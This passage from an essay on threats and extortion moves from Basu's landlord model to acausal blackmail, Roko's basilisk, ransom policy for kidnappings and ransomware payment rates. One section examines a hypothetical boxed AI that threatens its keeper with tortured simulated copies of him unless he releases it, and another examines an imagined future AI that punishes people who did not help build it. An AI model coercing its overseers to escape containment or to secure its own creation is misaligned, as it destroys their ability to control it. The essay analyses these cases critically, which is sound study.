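In that example, Alice had to do the damage herself, but a powerful person can often get others to do it. *One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) models a village with a landlord, a labourer and a merchant who sells to both of them. Economists had usually assumed that the harshest landlord would offer a labourer terms only just better than not working for him. Basu's landlord also threatens to stop buying from the merchant if the merchant trades with a labourer who has turned down the job.

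The landlord buys more than the labourer does, so a merchant who has to choose between them will keep the landlord. If the labourer refuses the job, he therefore also loses access to the shop. In Basu's model, this extra loss is exactly what he gains from trading with the merchant. Suppose he would normally want at least $100 for a month's work, and access to the shop is worth $30 a month to him beyond what he pays for the goods. The landlord can then get him to work for just over $70.

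Basu used this result to challenge Milton and Rose Friedman's claim that a voluntary exchange happens only if both parties expect to benefit from it. Everyone in the village chooses what is best for himself, yet the labourer would be better off if he had never met the landlord. Basu compared him to a man who gives a mugger his watch. The man chooses to give it up, but once the mugger has appeared, he can no longer keep both his watch and his life, whereas a customer in a shop can leave without buying anything.

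The cost test classifies the two messages differently. The landlord is threatening the merchant, because a boycott would deprive the landlord of goods he wants. But the merchant is warning the labourer when he says he may have to stop serving him, because keeping the larger customer is in the merchant's interest. A labourer who refuses all threats would still lose access to the shop. The merchant could defeat the landlord's threat by ignoring it, but he has little reason to try, because he keeps both customers as long as the labourer gives in.

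Basu acknowledged that the landlord might not want to carry out the boycott once the labourer had refused, but replied that people do make such threats in practice, and that a landlord could have a reputation for vindictiveness. *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (Hatlebakk, 2011) extended the model and found that the threat is credible even without repeated dealings if there is one landlord and several merchants, since the landlord can easily shop elsewhere. Hatlebakk also found support for the model in Nepalese wage data. Competition between landlords could affect wages without any threats, so the more relevant finding is that landlords' influence through merchants depended on how many landlords there were.

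Sometimes there is no landlord to resist. Basu built on Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, where people follow caste rules because others will shun them if they don't. The others do the shunning because they would be shunned themselves if they dealt with a rule-breaker. In Basu's version, everyone gives a wicked king part of their goods and refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't. If disobeying is worth *n* to a person, the king's punishment costs *k* and losing everyone's trade costs *d*, the person obeys whenever

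*n* < *k* + *d*

This can hold even if *k* is zero. The king might only snort at a disloyal subject, and Basu points out that no king is needed. He saw the same pattern in Václav Havel's account of a greengrocer in communist Eastern Europe who puts a political slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't believe the slogan but fears trouble from his superiors, who would punish him only because they also fear trouble.

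A reputation for refusing wouldn't protect the greengrocer, because his superiors' fear doesn't depend on whether he gives in. Everyone would have to stop obeying together. Akerlof showed that a coalition could break away from caste rules, but Basu replied that people might also shun anyone who tried to organize one. *Those who can't sort, steal*, a study of caste in rural India, points out that nobody is punished in Akerlof's model, because everyone expects punishment and obeys. A society without visible punishment may therefore still depend on threats.

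### Proxies and boulders

A threatener can also use a proxy who has reasons of his own to carry out the threat. Schelling's example is a motorist's insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist because backing down would hurt its position in later cases. A debt collection agency has the same advantage over a lender who might not bother to sue over $200. Schelling also mentioned a 1929 magazine report that a price-fixing organization in the garment trade paid racketeers to set off explosions at firms that cut their prices.

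The cost test can give the wrong answer when someone makes a threat through a proxy. Suppose Alice promises a man $600 if he presses her button after Bob refuses to give her $1,000. Pressing it costs the man $500, so he gains $100. Pressing is therefore his BATNA, and his message to Bob counts as a warning. But he and Alice lose $500 between them, and she hired him only to get Bob's money. If we treat them as one party, the test correctly classifies the message as a threat.

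Readers of Samin's post raised this problem when discussing his comparison between a threatener and a boulder. One worried that if people swerve for real boulders, threateners have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature. Another pointed out that a threatener could instead send a "minion" with no power to negotiate. Companies do something like this when they employ customer service staff whose job is to send people away with nothing and never pass a complaint to a manager.

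A third commenter replied that the target should look at whoever sent the minion, since that person benefits if the target gives in. In the same way, someone who turns himself into a rock for one encounter and collects the money afterwards is still an agent. Samin agreed, and thought the target should judge a threat by its origin. For example, a tenant should pay the rent if the landlord would evict non-payers to relet the flat, but not if the landlord made himself enjoy evictions so that tenants would pay more.

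The rule is easy to apply when the origin is known. The commenter regarded uncertainty about the origin as part of the game, and said that being deceived about the game isn't a problem only for logical decision theory. That is a fair defence of the theory, but Bob still has to decide what to do when he doesn't know the origin.

Suppose strangers each demand $1,000 from Bob, and all of them would press the button if he refused because they would enjoy it. Some have always had this taste. The others made themselves acquire it in the hope of being paid, and Bob can't tell which are which. Suppose also that he would receive 100 demands if he always paid, and that nobody would acquire the taste if he always refused.

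| Strangers who always had the taste | Strangers who acquired it to get paid | Bob's loss if he always pays | His loss if he always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 90 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | 80 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Refusing is better only if more than nine in ten demands come from people who changed themselves to get paid. This is optimistic, because anyone who acquired the taste before learning about Bob's policy would still press the button. The table also assumes that Bob can replace the money he loses each time. Judging threats by their origin therefore does little to help Bob against strangers when refusing is expensive and genuine cases are fairly common.

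Bob may find it easier to expose a proxy than a change in Alice's tastes. A proxy usually has to pass the money on, so Bob may be able to trace it to Alice. If she has learned to enjoy pressing the button herself, there is no onward payment to trace.

Targets can use representatives too. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens to raise some other tariff as a punishment. If the other country's delegates have no instructions about other goods, the threat can't get them to concede anything. A target is also safer if the threatener can't reach them. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture a prisoner until the man's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo then threatens to torture the brother unless she sleeps with him. Schelling observed that she would have been better off if Angelo had never known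 who she was.

### Punishing one target to keep others paying

Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of ten people, and only Bob refuses. The other nine will pay if she punishes him but not if she lets him off. Punishing Bob costs her $500 and protects $9,000. Even if the nine might pay anyway, punishing him is worthwhile if it makes each of them about six percentage points more likely to pay.

Alice now has a reason to punish Bob even if she knows he will never pay, because if she left him alone, the others would see that refusing works. By the responsiveness test, her demand counts as a threat to the group, since she would leave all ten alone if none of them would ever pay. It doesn't count as a threat to Bob, since convincing her that he can't respond wouldn't help him.

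Bob's best chance may be to refuse in private. Schelling noted that a party with no public to impress may try to keep the other side's public out of the negotiation. If the nine never learn that Bob refused, Alice gains nothing by punishing him and saves $500 if she doesn't.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1974) identified a difficulty with the idea that punishing one target deters the rest. In his game, a chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. In each town, the chain earns 5 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market or nothing by starting a price war. Fighting the first few competitors seems a sensible way to keep the others out.

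But in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain should share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town won't deter the last competitor, and the chain should share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence much more plausible than this conclusion. He suggested that explaining how people really behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

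Trockel (1986) lists later attempts to resolve the paradox, including 1982 work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Kreps and Wilson showed that deterrence can work if competitors have even a small doubt about the chain's motives. Their reasoning also applies to Alice if she threatens her ten targets one at a time, with everyone watching, and there is a small chance that she enjoys pressing the button and would always press it after a refusal.

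The tenth target should pay only if he thinks this chance is above 10%, because an ordinary Alice would have nobody left to impress. An ordinary Alice might punish the ninth to make the tenth believe that she enjoys it, so the ninth should pay if the chance is above 1%. The threshold is 0.1% for the eighth target and keeps falling by a factor of ten with each earlier one. If everyone starts out thinking there is a 1 in 500 chance that Alice enjoys pressing the button, the first eight pay and she doesn't have to press it. Backing down even once would show that she is ordinary, so she has a strong reason to punish anyone who refuses early on.

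### How the audience changes the incentives

Bob too may have an audience of other people who might threaten him. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares situations with different numbers of threateners and targets.

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | No audience, so the result depends on the two parties | Punishing one refuser keeps the others paying |
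| Many threateners | The target has a strong reason to refuse, since paying encourages others | Both sides have reputations to protect, and the result is hard to predict |

Armstrong describes the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union as a case of one against one, because neither had other rivals of similar power to impress. A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is a single target facing many threateners. The terrorists have no other targets to frighten, so they have less reason to carry out a threat that has failed.

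Bob needs a much larger audience to make refusing worthwhile than Alice needs to make punishing him worthwhile. Punishing him costs her $500, which she recovers if it gets her one more payment of $1,000. If she is certain to press the button, refusing costs him $10,000, so it has to prevent at least ten later demands for $1,000 to leave him better off. If several people threaten him at once, though, he may be unable to pay them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that such "threat auctions" would work badly for the threateners, because giving in becomes so expensive that the target may as well refuse.

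Armstrong thinks an audience has the opposite effect on what he calls brinksmanship, where someone threatens to ruin a deal unless the other side offers better terms. If a widget seller walks away from every buyer who won't pay $18, buyers hear about it and go to other shops. She gains little from carrying out her threat, so buyers can safely refuse.

A reader objected that Walmart had used this kind of pressure to get low prices from its suppliers. Armstrong replied that small suppliers might go out of business if they couldn't sell to a buyer that large. In his example, a supplier wants $10.50, and Walmart refuses and publicizes the refusal, even though finding another supplier will cost it at least $11 in total. The other suppliers can't simply avoid Walmart, so its reputation makes them lower their prices. The effect of a public refusal therefore depends mainly on whether the audience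 can take its business elsewhere.

### Nuking rocks

*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* uses the audience effect to challenge Yudkowsky's rock argument. It describes an imagined threatener who sometimes presses Nuke against a rock to show its other victims that they can't escape by turning themselves into rocks. Those victims then keep cooperating while the threatener defects.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who accept losses to punish "rocks", players who never give in. This threatener fits that exception, but it may simply want to profit from everyone else, without any unusual hatred of rocks. The objector argues that the target then faces another player who will never back down, so it makes sense to cooperate.

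How well this works depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing. With the payoffs used earlier, the threatener gets 5 points from each victim who cooperates and 1 from a victim who defects, so obedience is worth 4 points. Pressing Nuke gives it −100 instead of 1, a loss of 101, so each rock it nukes must keep at least 26 other victims obedient to make up for the loss. If it had to nuke every rock, four rocks among a hundred victims would make the policy unprofitable. Alice loses so little by pressing her button that two-thirds of her targets would have to refuse to make her policy unprofitable.

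A defender of refusing can answer that the threatener nukes rocks only because other victims give in. But as with Alice's threats to a crowd, refusing protects the targets only if enough of them refuse, so a single rock among victims who give in still gets destroyed.

Targets may find it hard to refuse together. Schelling imagined one man with six bullets holding up twenty others. They could overpower him, but he could stop them by announcing that he would shoot whoever moved first, or any two who talked to each other. If fourteen of them could force the other six to advance, he would have to surrender, and even those six would benefit from having no choice.

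Retaliation raises similar problems. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a button that lets Bob destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. Bob's button alone raises the cost of punishing him to $2,500, still much less than the $9,000 she could protect. If four of the ten targets had such buttons and would use them whenever she punished anyone, punishing Bob would cost her $8,500, and at most six people would be left to pay her. But retaliating would cost each of the four as much as paying Alice, so each would prefer to leave it to the others.

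### When to ignore an outsider

Bob and Dana can justifiably ignore Alice's threat if the damage would gain her nothing in itself, she has no one else to impress, and she learns before committing herself that they will ignore it. But if she wants to discourage nine other owners from selling to Dana, she may spend $10 to punish Bob even when she is certain that he will sell. Bob and Dana should then take the damage into account when deciding on the sale, even though Alice is still making a threat.

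If Bob and Dana can't tell which situation they are in, they can agree on a price that depends on what Alice does. Dana pays $50 for the painting and promises another $30 if the damage happens. Bob and Dana each gain $50 if Alice does nothing and $20 if she carries out the threat. Bob has no reason to invite real damage, because it would leave him $30 worse off, but Dana should make sure that nobody is secretly reimbursing him.

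This works because the sale is worth more than the damage. If Alice threatened to do $120 of damage, Dana could promise to pay half of it, but she and the other party to the sale would still lose $10 each whenever Alice followed through. Selling would then be worthwhile on average only if the chance of damage were below five in six. If they thought the chance was higher, they would be justified in calling off the sale, unless they expected that to bring more threats later.

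## Threats between agents that cannot communicate

Decision theorists have asked whether a threat could work even if the threatener cannot contact the target. The target would work out for itself that some agent would punish it for not complying, and that agent would act on a prediction of how the target reasons. People who discuss such threats usually call them acausal extortion or acausal blackmail.

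The idea that agents could threaten each other without communicating grew out of work on cooperation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers two identical programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Neither program's choice affects the other's, but they will make the same choice because they run the same code. Each does better if both cooperate than if both defect, so under logical decision theory (LDT) they should cooperate, even if they run a century apart. If agents can cooperate in this way, one might also be able to threaten another.

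### How a threat could work without a message

Suppose Alice is a program that someone will run for the first time next year. Bob knows this and has a copy of her code. She will want $1,000 from him and will be able to see whether he left it. Bob works out from the code that she will press the button if he didn't, so he leaves the money before anyone runs her. When Alice runs, she finds the money and doesn't press the button.

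*Roko's basilisk*, an article on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses a similar case to show that a threat's success can depend on the threatener's decision theory. If Alice follows causal decision theory, Bob has already either paid or not by the time she runs, so pressing the button would only waste $500. Bob can see this in her code, so he keeps his money. If she follows LDT, she takes into account that Bob's prediction and her choice come from the same code. She gets paid only if she is a program that would press the button, so she may have a reason to press it.

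This kind of threat requires much more than an ordinary one:

- Bob has to understand Alice well enough to tell whether she would really punish him.
- Alice has to understand Bob well enough to know that he took her into account.
- She has to expect him to pay because she would punish a refusal. If he would pay anyway, or refuse anyway, punishing him is pointless.
- She needs a reason to press the button after he has refused, when she can't get anything more from him.

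In Mechanical Blackmail, Fiona learns from the letter what the threatener wants and that the program is already running, whereas Bob has to work out both himself.

Bob's fear alone doesn't give Alice a motive to punish him for refusing. Suppose one person in ten would leave her the money whatever she is like, because they can't read her code and don't want to take chances. She can collect from them without ever pressing the button. Punishing everyone who refuses is worthwhile only if it gets more than 40% of people to pay. At 40%, the extra payers bring in an average of $300 per person, and punishing the other 60% costs her the same amount.

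### The keeper and his copies

Stuart Armstrong described an AI that its makers keep in a sealed computer, where it can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave. It tells Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years. Dave doesn't care about copies of himself. The AI replies that it will put all the copies in the situation he was in five minutes ago, give them the same experiences he has had since, and torture only those that refuse to let it out. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

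This threat does involve a message, but the AI can't touch the real Dave, so the threat depends entirely on how well the AI can predict and reproduce him. If there are three million copies and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, he has about a one in three million chance of being the original. Adam Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" defends this way of assigning probabilities and concludes that a villain who receives a similar threat should surrender.

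One defender of Fiona's refusal had drawn the opposite conclusion from simulation, arguing that a simulated Fiona who refuses prevents the real letter from being sent. Yudkowsky gave Armstrong a similar answer. He said he would always press the reset button, so an AI that had enough information to copy him would predict that threatening him was pointless. An AI that has only a few typed conversations with Dave has little information for building an accurate copy, and an inaccurate copy may not predict what he will do.

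The AI could offer to prove that it has committed itself to the torture. In the discussion of Armstrong's case, one participant asked why anyone would check such a proof, when the target is better off if the threatener can't make its commitment believable. Another suggested that the AI could also commit to punishing a refusal to check. But Dave would need a reason to believe that commitment, and he could refuse to check that too.

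### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to a possible future superintelligent AI. The AI would pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, a goal Yudkowsky had proposed. Because it would do so much good, it would want to be created as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival and hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. It would be especially likely to punish people who had thought about this argument, since they were better placed to predict the punishment. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

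The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put people in danger. Most commenters on LessWrong rejected it. They objected that once the AI existed, it would only waste resources by punishing people for what they had already done.

Yudkowsky agreed in 2014 that this was the most obvious objection, but said it relies on causal decision theory, which he rejects. He therefore put more weight on what the target would have to know. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. To rule out the possibility that the AI would act this way, a person would need to know a great deal about it, and Yudkowsky thought nobody knew enough. He also thought it obvious that an AI with the goal he had proposed wouldn't torture people.

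Yudkowsky first responded by calling Roko an idiot, deleting the post and banning the subject from LessWrong, a ban that lasted several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but worried that someone might find a version of the argument that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. The ban drew much more attention to the argument. RationalWiki took it as a sign that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, and in 2014 *Slate* published an article calling the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own account of the affair, says that such reports offered no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban itself, although it quotes the critics and Yudkowsky's angry comment at length.

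The argument has frightened some people. A LessWrong moderator writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about one new user a month arrives worried about it or something similar, and that explaining further rarely reassures them. The basilisk also interests researchers as a cultural phenomenon. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Beth Singler that discusses it as an implicitly religious thought experiment.

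### Refusing a threat that nobody has sent

In the same angry comment, Yudkowsky recommended accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail, so that nobody has a motive to attempt it. This is the usual argument for refusing threats, but it is stronger when the threatener can't send a message. An ordinary threatener can send the same letter to a thousand strangers without knowing who will pay. Alice, who can't contact Bob, can influence him only if she has good reason to think that he is predicting her and will respond. If she can predict him well enough to know this, she can also tell when he would refuse.

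Schwarz's objection that the blackmail has already begun is also weaker here, because Bob never receives a letter. His only evidence of a threat is his own reasoning about what Alice might do.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could protect itself much as Schwarz's proud man does, by publicly changing its goals so that giving in would count as a heavy loss. But in an acausal case, the AI could not announce the change, so a distant threatener would have to predict it.

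Nobody has proved that Yudkowsky's recommendation is correct. He admitted in 2010 that the theory he relied on wasn't developed enough to prove it, and *Roko's basilisk* acknowledges that there is still no formal account of an equilibrium without blackmail. It adds that nobody has shown that LDT agents would give in, either.

Even a perfectly predictable refuser isn't safe from a threatener that committed itself before considering how anyone would respond. But Bob could protect himself by giving in only if he knew that Alice had made such a commitment and what she demanded. Without access to her code, he knows only that someone might have made one.

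A threatener might also carry out the threat because enough other people would give in. If hardly anyone would pay, Alice would do better to punish only those who refused after thinking about her seriously, because people who think about her seriously might be more likely to pay. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (April 2026, reader score −8) argues that some people will likely obey the basilisk because so many find it deeply disturbing. Some people might therefore comply out of fear, but the threatener could benefit from their fear without punishing anyone.

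The same post suggests that an AI could save resources by carrying out its punishments in only a small, random fraction of the possible worlds in which it exists. But this also makes refusing less risky. If Alice presses the button after only one refusal in a hundred, refusing costs Bob an average of $100, much less than the $1,000 she wants. She would have to threaten more than $100,000 of harm to make paying cheaper for him than refusing.

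### Threateners with opposite demands

Giving in might also get Bob punished. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* recounts an argument by the LessWrong user Interstice that many AIs might want to influence the people who could create them. One might punish everyone who didn't help create it, while a rival might punish everyone who did, so it would be impossible to obey both.

The threats don't have to cancel out exactly for this argument to work. If Bob has to pay $1,000 to avoid a possible loss of $10,000, he should pay only if

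(chance of punishment if he refuses) − (chance of punishment if he pays) > 10%

If he estimates the two chances at 3% and 2%, paying saves him only $100 on average. So he can think one threatener is more likely than its rival and still be right to ignore both.

Even a slight imbalance matters when the threatened harm is large enough. If Bob stood to lose $10 million, the same one-percentage-point difference would be worth $100,000, and he should pay. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh any cost. Many people think paying the stranger must be a mistake, but they disagree about why.

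*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the basilisk is more plausible than the mugger because many people expect a superintelligent AI, possibly within decades. That is a reason to expect an AI, but not one that punishes people for failing to help create it. The post also argues that rival AIs could cooperate instead of making conflicting demands. They might all prefer that people help create some AI. But helping create one AI may make another less likely, so the rivals would first have to agree on which one people should help.

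Dave could create a conflicting incentive on purpose. In the discussion of Armstrong's case, one participant proposed that Dave promise to build a trustworthy AI later and have it make far more copies of him in the same situation. The later AI would give these copies a blissful life if they refused to let the boxed AI out. Suppose the boxed AI makes three million copies and the later AI makes 300 million. If Dave is a copy, he is then 100 times as likely to be rewarded for refusing as to be tortured for it. This helps only if he can keep his promise, and if a 99% chance of bliss outweighs a 1% chance of torture. The participant warned that it wouldn't work for someone who cares far more about avoiding suffering than about happiness.

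### What a person can know about a distant agent

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that you would need an enormous brain to make a specific deal with a superintelligent AI by imagining it, and that vaguely picturing such an AI doesn't count. Another worried user posted the question *Is acausal extortion possible?* on LessWrong. On threats from other possible worlds, one reply made the more basic point that we don't even know those worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them.

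*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that a person doesn't need to understand the whole AI, because most of its mind has nothing to do with the decision to punish, and the argument for punishing is simple enough for anyone to follow. But a person who follows the argument still doesn't know whether the AI would act on it. An AI that punishes people could go through the same argument as one that considers punishing them and decides against it. Bob could tell the two apart if he had their code, but a person who has only imagined them can't.

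This defence depends on human ignorance, so it may not protect AI systems. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed. Such AIs might be able to predict each other much better than we can predict them. But Yudkowsky's point about motivation would still apply, because a target has little reason to try hard to understand a threatener if doing so gives the threatener a reason to carry out its threat.

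### Trade without contact

An agent can ignore acausal threats and still respond to acausal offers. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes an example by the researcher Andrew Critch in which one civilization cares about animals and another, which it can never contact, cares about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips because it expects the second to give some animals happy lives in return. By the responsiveness test used for the noisy neighbour, the paperclip lovers are making an offer. If they knew that the first civilization would never respond, they would have no reason to help any animals, and the first civilization would be worse off. The basilisk is making a threat, because a person would be better off if it knew they would never respond.

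Critch expects distant agents to rely on general arguments about what many of them would accept, because simulating each other would take a lot of computation. He also expects these arguments to favour shared norms, such as respecting boundaries, over deals between two parties. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that such norms may not protect people, because superintelligent agents might exclude humans from them, much as humans exclude animals from their agreements. If so, humans would have to rely on the other reasons for thinking the threats don't work.

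Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied how much agents could gain from this kind of trade. In the model, agents in distant parts of the universe have different values but reason alike, so each agent's decision to help the others is evidence that they will help it too. Without trade, each would spend everything on its own values, with diminishing returns. The possible gain rises with the chance an agent assigns to the others having different values, up to an even chance. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the gain is about 41% when that chance is one half, 5% when it is a quarter, and less than 1% when it is a tenth. If returns diminish faster, the gain shrinks more slowly as the chance falls.

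The agents in this model make no explicit threats, so Treutlein thought coercion shouldn't affect which compromise they choose. But they still have to judge what each would do without a compromise. If they use the threat point from Nash's 1953 theory, some agents can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values. Treutlein left open which disagreement point such agents should use, and suggested that Diffractor's work on resisting threats might help.

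## Evidence on whether refusal deters

Nobody can count the threats that distant agents decide not to make, but kidnappings and ransomware attacks are better documented, and many people have turned down bad offers in experiments. The argument for refusing predicts fewer threats against a known refuser only if the threatener knows the target's policy, can tell the target from others who would give in, and loses something by carrying out the threat. Few real threats meet all of these conditions.

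### Keeping a pledge once someone is a hostage

In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's killer. In answer to a question at a press conference, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. A few hours after hearing this, the hostage-takers killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains that Nixon's answer became general American policy.

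In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used game theory to ask when a government would want to bind itself like this. Before anyone is taken hostage, a pledge to refuse seems to carry little risk, because the government never has to keep it if kidnappers all believe it and want only a ransom. But if kidnappers seize someone anyway, the pledge has already failed to deter them, and the government must weigh the harm of conceding against the harm of losing that particular hostage. It can't know in advance how great the harm of losing the hostage would be, so it may face a case in which it would rather break its word.

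Suppose a kidnapping costs a group $100,000 to carry out and a ransom would bring in $1,000,000. If a government that has pledged not to pay ransoms would still pay for one hostage in five, perhaps a minister or a child, the group makes an average profit of $100,000 per kidnapping. The pledge deters the group only if exceptions are rarer than one in ten. Even a pledge without exceptions may not deter a group that wants publicity.

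Governments do make exceptions. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get American hostages out of Lebanon, and the captors kidnapped more people while releasing others. The table gives the share of kidnappings that ended in concessions, from data that Jenkins quotes.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
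| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers got concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from countries with a reputation for paying. Other governments may have made some of these concessions, but kidnappers wouldn't care who made them. Any test of the American pledge not to make concessions that uses data from before 2001 is therefore partly a test of a policy that wasn't being followed.

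### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The figures in the table come from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), the study most favourable to refusing. It compared the United States and Britain with the other two groups of countries. It estimated how earlier concessions affected later kidnappings, using a statistical model that lets the underlying rate of kidnappings jump at dates estimated from the data. For 2001 to 2013, it estimated that kidnappers' successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries, and for 1978 to 2013, 26% to 57% more. An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), also found that past concessions generated more new kidnappings than any other factor it examined.

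These estimates measure the effect of concessions and are weaker evidence about the effect of a pledge. Eight of the ten countries that reportedly pay belong to the European Union, so the groups also overlap and the study doesn't provide three independent tests. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were working in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Kidnappings of Europeans there could have risen after ransom payments without the payments being the main cause.

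Other researchers found no sign that refusing protects a country's citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) compiled a list from public sources of 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, West Point researchers who studied jihadist kidnappings, also concluded that nationality didn't seem to influence who was kidnapped, as kidnappers often took whoever was within reach.

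Counts like these can't rule out deterrence. New America's totals don't adjust for how many Americans and French people were within kidnappers' reach, and many countries have far more Americans than French people. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans in a database covering 1970 to 2016, or about eight a year, which is too few to show a modest effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Government Will Not Pay Ransom* claims that kidnappers in West Africa are less interested in Americans, but describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

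The evidence on what happens after a kidnapping is clearer. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, while all four Americans died.

A rough calculation can combine the two sets of results. If Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate is right, a country that has 100 hostages when it refuses concessions would have 187 if it made them. At the American rate of release, 75 of the 100 don't go free. At the European rate, about 36 of the 187 don't. Refusing would leave fewer people captive or dead only if concessions made kidnappings nearly four times as common. This calculation overstates the case against refusing, because jihadists' hatred of the United States explains some of the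 difference in release rates, and because ransoms pay for other attacks. But it shows that a policy can deter some kidnappings and still be worse for hostages overall.

A country that starts refusing to pay may also suffer before kidnappers learn about the change. France tried to take a harder line in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths on New America's list came after that. Some of those hostages died in rescue attempts, though, and France didn't stop paying altogether.

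### How well kidnapping fits the theory

Kidnappers may not know a government's policy, and those who do have reason to doubt it. The American government has never banned families and employers from paying, and it has often let other governments make concessions. In 118 of the 356 American cases, nobody identified the kidnappers, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash. An American whose employer will pay is a good target for such criminals, whatever the government's policy is.

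When one target refuses to pay, kidnappers can switch to another. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal protected officials partly by shifting the risk to executives. Italy and Colombia later outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

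A criminal gang that kills a hostage loses the only thing it has to sell, but a terrorist group may gain publicity and recruits from the killing. If the group holds hostages from several countries, it can also kill those whose governments refuse to pay in order to frighten the other governments into paying, as Alice might punish Bob to make her other nine targets comply.

Jenkins concludes that kidnappings fall mainly when the police catch kidnappers and break up their groups. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because kidnappers expect to go to prison. These families are fairly safe because of law enforcement rather than how they respond to threats.

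### Fewer ransomware victims are paying

Ransomware gangs encrypt an organization's files, steal copies of them, or both, then demand money to unlock the files or keep them private. From April to June 2026, 19% of the victims that Coveware by Veeam dealt with paid, according to the company's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). This was its lowest rate on record, down from 36% two years earlier. Among victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, 15% paid.

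Coveware's figures come from its own cases, which it says aren't a representative sample. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, 48% of victims with encrypted data said they had paid. CISO Platform's *Ransomware Trends* (2026) reports that 69% of organizations in a yearly Verizon study refused to pay, a larger share than the year before. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025 and that gangs still collected about $820 million (cited in Zorz, 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). The estimates differ on how many victims pay, but both Coveware's cases and Verizon's study show the share falling.

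The number of attacks hasn't fallen with the payment rate. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that payments dropped while the number of victims that gangs publicly claimed reached an all-time high. But these claims are a poor measure of attacks, because gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. If a gang attacks 1,000 organizations, it has 640 left to name when 36% pay and 810 when 19% pay, so claims could rise by more than a quarter without any more attacks.

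Gangs care about how much an attack earns, which depends on both the size of payments and how often victims pay. The average payment Coveware recorded rose by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $1.88 million, while the share of victims paying fell from 23% to 19%. Multiplying the two gives an average of about $357,000 per case, up from about $157,000 in the previous quarter. A few very large payments caused most of the increase, and the median payment halved to $150,000. Still, a fall in the payment rate doesn't by itself show that attacks have become less profitable.

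Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) argues that shrinking profits were making gangs choose victims more carefully and go after large companies that could afford large ransoms. Refusing may have changed whom gangs attack more than how often. Gangs also can't easily identify refusers in advance. Many still attack whatever is poorly protected, and only find out whether the victim will pay after they break in.

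### Data that a gang can sell anyway

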